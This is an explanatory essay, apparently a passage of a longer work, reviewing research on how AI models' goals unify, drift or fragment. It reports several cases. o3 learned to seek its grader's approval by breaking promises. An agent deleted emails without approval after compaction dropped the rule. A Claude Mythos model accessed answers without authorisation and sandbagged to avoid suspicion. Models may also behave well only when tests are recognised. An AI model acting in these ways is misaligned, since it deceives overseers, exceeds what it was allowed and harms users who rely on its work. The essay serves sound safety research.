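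The researchers describe such a model as a weighted mixture of policies, much as Chawla and colleagues described a mixture of rankings. Training increases the weight of whichever policy earns the most reward, and nothing in the formula merges Alice with Bob. If training rewarded A and B questions equally, the two policies would earn the same reward and the formula's weights would not change. A real network is more flexible and could learn to be Alice on A questions and Bob on B questions, which would earn full reward and still leave two characters. Since the researchers planted the characters themselves, the experiment shows that reward can select among dispositions without unifying them, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

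Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more order in agents that were not designed to be divided. These were simple networks that take an image of a maze as input and have no language. The researchers trained 108 of them to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, then trained most of them on a second object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never been trained to seek, and recorded which it reached first. For each agent, a single list of scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Such a good fit can hide some cyclic preferences, as it can with language models, but nothing in the training required the agents' preferences to be even this consistent. So reinforcement learning can make choices fairly consistent in an agent that cannot reflect.

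After the second round of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, and those trained on more distinct features pursued more kinds of object. They seem to have accumulated goals without merging them.

The best evidence of unification in a language model concerns an aim that its developers did not want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, to test whether the model had come to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to observe because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

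The researchers therefore trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of runs in which they broke the promise.

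| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests where the preferences were about trivial matters such as double quotation marks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's sensitivity to them changed comparatively little during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that the honesty result held in a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports.

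Training thus appears to have given o3 a motive that influenced its behavior on quite different tasks. If so, long-range unity can increase while word-deed agreement falls, because a model that consistently seeks its grader's approval will break a promise whenever it expects the grader to reward that. But the unity was far from complete. The trend varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of task. The same model might try to please the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its training.

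It is also unclear how much the written reasoning contributed, because no comparison run trained o3 without it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two stages of o3 mentioned a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so some of the behaviour probably occurred without any explicit argument for it. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning concluded that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is", rather than the common view that the model simply wanted reward for the task in hand.

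### Drift during long tasks

Even if training gives a model a goal, the model may not keep to it throughout a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and tracked their behaviour over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period under pressure from competing goals. This seemed to happen partly because the agents increasingly continued the patterns in their transcripts as the transcripts grew longer.

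*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with newer models. An agent runs an imaginary investment fund and has to maximise profit, while news items and messages press it to favour companies with low emissions. Drift is 0 when the agent puts all its money into the stocks its goal calls for, and 1 when it puts all of it into the opposing ones. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini had a drift score at or very near 0.

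The newer models did much worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had been mismanaging for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the mismanagement. With reasoning on, models resisted this better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably.

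In a related test, the agents had to reduce emissions first and then switch to profit. Many of them put new money into profitable stocks when the goal changed, but kept the old holdings they should have sold. Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini performed much better once the instructions stated that the budget included stocks it already owned.

Reasoning helped most clearly when the researchers reversed an agent's goal halfway through but left its earlier messages in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while the version with reasoning usually adopted the new one. Reasoning did control behaviour here, but the result is weak evidence about any lasting aim of the model's own, because the model was obeying its current instructions.

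An agent can also drift from its instructions because of a more stable underlying disposition. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row with a standing rule, such as to favour speed over repeated security checks. Comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini always followed the speed rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule every time. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. The agent was moving steadily towards a value that it had probably acquired in training, although a record of its broken rules would make it look erratic. The pattern did not hold for every model, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure. All the conflicts involved security or privacy, so other values might behave differently.

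### What survives in an agent's notes

A model can read only so much text at once. When a long task exceeds that limit, the software usually has the model summarise its work, deletes the history and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. An agent can keep information in its current text, in outside notes or in its weights, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a trade-off among these places between how long information lasts and how accurately it survives. Summaries could in principle carry the results of reflection through a task that takes days, giving the model something like a diary that it always reads before acting.

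In practice, the summaries preserve the task much better than the rules for doing it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild two existing programs under three rules against cheating, including bans on copying the original and using the internet. The goal and the agent's progress survived, largely because the agent could reread its own files. But on average the first summary left out one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

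*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to get approval before deleting emails. The summary of its context omitted this condition and described the job as deleting promotional messages and spam. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without asking. No summarising method in the paper kept more than 28.6% of a sample of naturally occurring constraints from coding sessions.

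Forgetting also makes agents worse at completing tasks. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that agents had completed successfully, replaced the history partway through with a summary, and had twelve models try to finish them. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, at 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Developers can train models to write better summaries, but *RECAP* (2026) explains that this is hard because the reward comes only at the end of the task. The reward also depends on many later actions, so it is a noisy measure of whether any one summary was good. *RECAP* is about task performance, but the same problem would apply to a rule that the agent can break without losing reward.

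These losses could make an agent more single-minded. It begins with a goal and several limits on how to pursue it, and may end with only the goal, without having reflected on either. An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it. Still, this is a simpler way for motivations to become unified than the one most people imagine, in which a model reasons its way to a consistent set of values.

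### Ngo's case for eventual unity

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo expects values to become more coherent through a balance between two pressures. Simplicity favours a few broad values, while what he calls conservatism favours keeping the values an agent already has. When a model's values conflict in a new situation, it may reason about how to trade them off, and training may then build the result into its weights. Under Cushman's theory, each of a person's habits could become its own goal, but Ngo adds a reason for the goals to merge.

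He also suggests that if developers reward a model for describing its intentions accurately before each task, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify. The students who analysed their reasons for liking a poster may have done something similar when they chose the funny one, which was easier to praise than the Monet. A model trained this way could end up with its motives unified around whatever is easiest to put into words. Unlike the students, it might not return to its earlier tastes, because training could have changed those too.

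One reader objected in the comments that an agent with three values has no reason to replace them with a fourth that generates all three. It could instead use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking it against the originals. The reader also pointed out that the human examples mostly come from deliberate moral philosophy, which is nothing like the gradual adjustment of a network's weights. Ngo replied that the original values give no clear answer when they conflict, and that a capable mind will notice and correct this. Another commenter answered that an agent could do so by adding exceptions, as a chess expert's rules become finer and more numerous with experience. That would settle the conflicts without making the values simpler, and it seems at least as good a description of how most people cope with conflicting values.

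Ngo calls the idea speculative and describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. An agent that wants resources in general but trains only where money is available might end up wanting money. The same process could remove a hidden aim that rarely affects what the model does, since training would do little to preserve it. The o3 results fit his prediction that broader motives can absorb narrower ones, but they don't fit easily with his expectation that a desire for reward will eventually give way to aims in the outside world. He expects this change because it is unclear what a desire for reward would require after training. Nobody has yet followed a model long enough to see this happen.

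Human experience is therefore a reasonable guide to how reasoning will affect a model within a session, if nothing preserves the model's conclusions. But people have never undergone anything comparable to repeated training on that reasoning, so their experience is a poor guide to its effects. The experiments on training include a case where reward left two policies separate and a case where it strengthened a broad motive, but none isolates the effect of reasoning on whether separate goals merge.

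### How much unity scheming requires

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith assumes that a model is goal-directed and sets out what else scheming requires. The model must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. It must also seek reward because it expects this to give it, or other AI systems, more power later.

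None of these conditions excludes mixed motives. Carlsmith compares a partial schemer to an employee who wants good performance reviews both for their own sake and because he needs the money. He asks whether such a model is "enough of a schemer" to be dangerous. Specifically, he asks whether it would still behave well in a test designed to tempt it into revealing itself, support a takeover long after the episode, deliberately do badly at some tasks, or undermine its overseers early. Strong pressure for reward might also make its motives less mixed over time, because training would weaken any that reduced its reward. Looser training would leave more of those motives in place.

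People often deceive and plan with badly divided motives. A bookkeeper might steal from a firm he is fond of, believe in honesty and resolve every Sunday to stop, and still keep two sets of accounts for ten years. He needs a good memory and a motive that returns whenever he opens the ledger, but he need not organise the rest of his life around theft. His guilt may make him careful, and his skill at explaining himself will help him answer an auditor's questions.

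Schemes differ in how long the motive has to last. In the o3 experiment, a model that broke a promise had to keep its aim only until the end of the task. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that involved planning and concealment within a single episode. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

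A plan that runs across many episodes demands more of the model, which has to give up something now for a benefit that may arrive months later and go to another copy of itself. Since each session normally starts without memory of the last, the aim has to be stored in the weights or in notes that later copies will read and accept. Arike and colleagues therefore argue that scheming becomes much more dangerous once a model can follow a deceptive goal over a long period. Menon and colleagues infer that making agents resistant to drift, which users want, also removes a current limit on deception.

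Fragmentation could help overseers catch a long-term schemer, because its other dispositions might reveal its scheming. If a model has a 90% chance of hiding its scheming in each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 12% chance of hiding it in all of 20 tests. But the tests may not be independent. A model whose behaviour changes with the situation may behave differently whenever the situation looks like a test, and then none of the tests will reveal the scheming.

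Barzdukas and colleagues produced a simple version of this problem with six kinds of task. After they trained a model on three of them, it performed those three and consistently refused the others. In another experiment, they labelled tasks by year. A model trained on 2025 tasks still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Developers who tested such a model only on the tasks it was trained on would wrongly conclude that it was cooperative. They would make this mistake even though no hidden goal connects the model's refusals and it has never planned anything.
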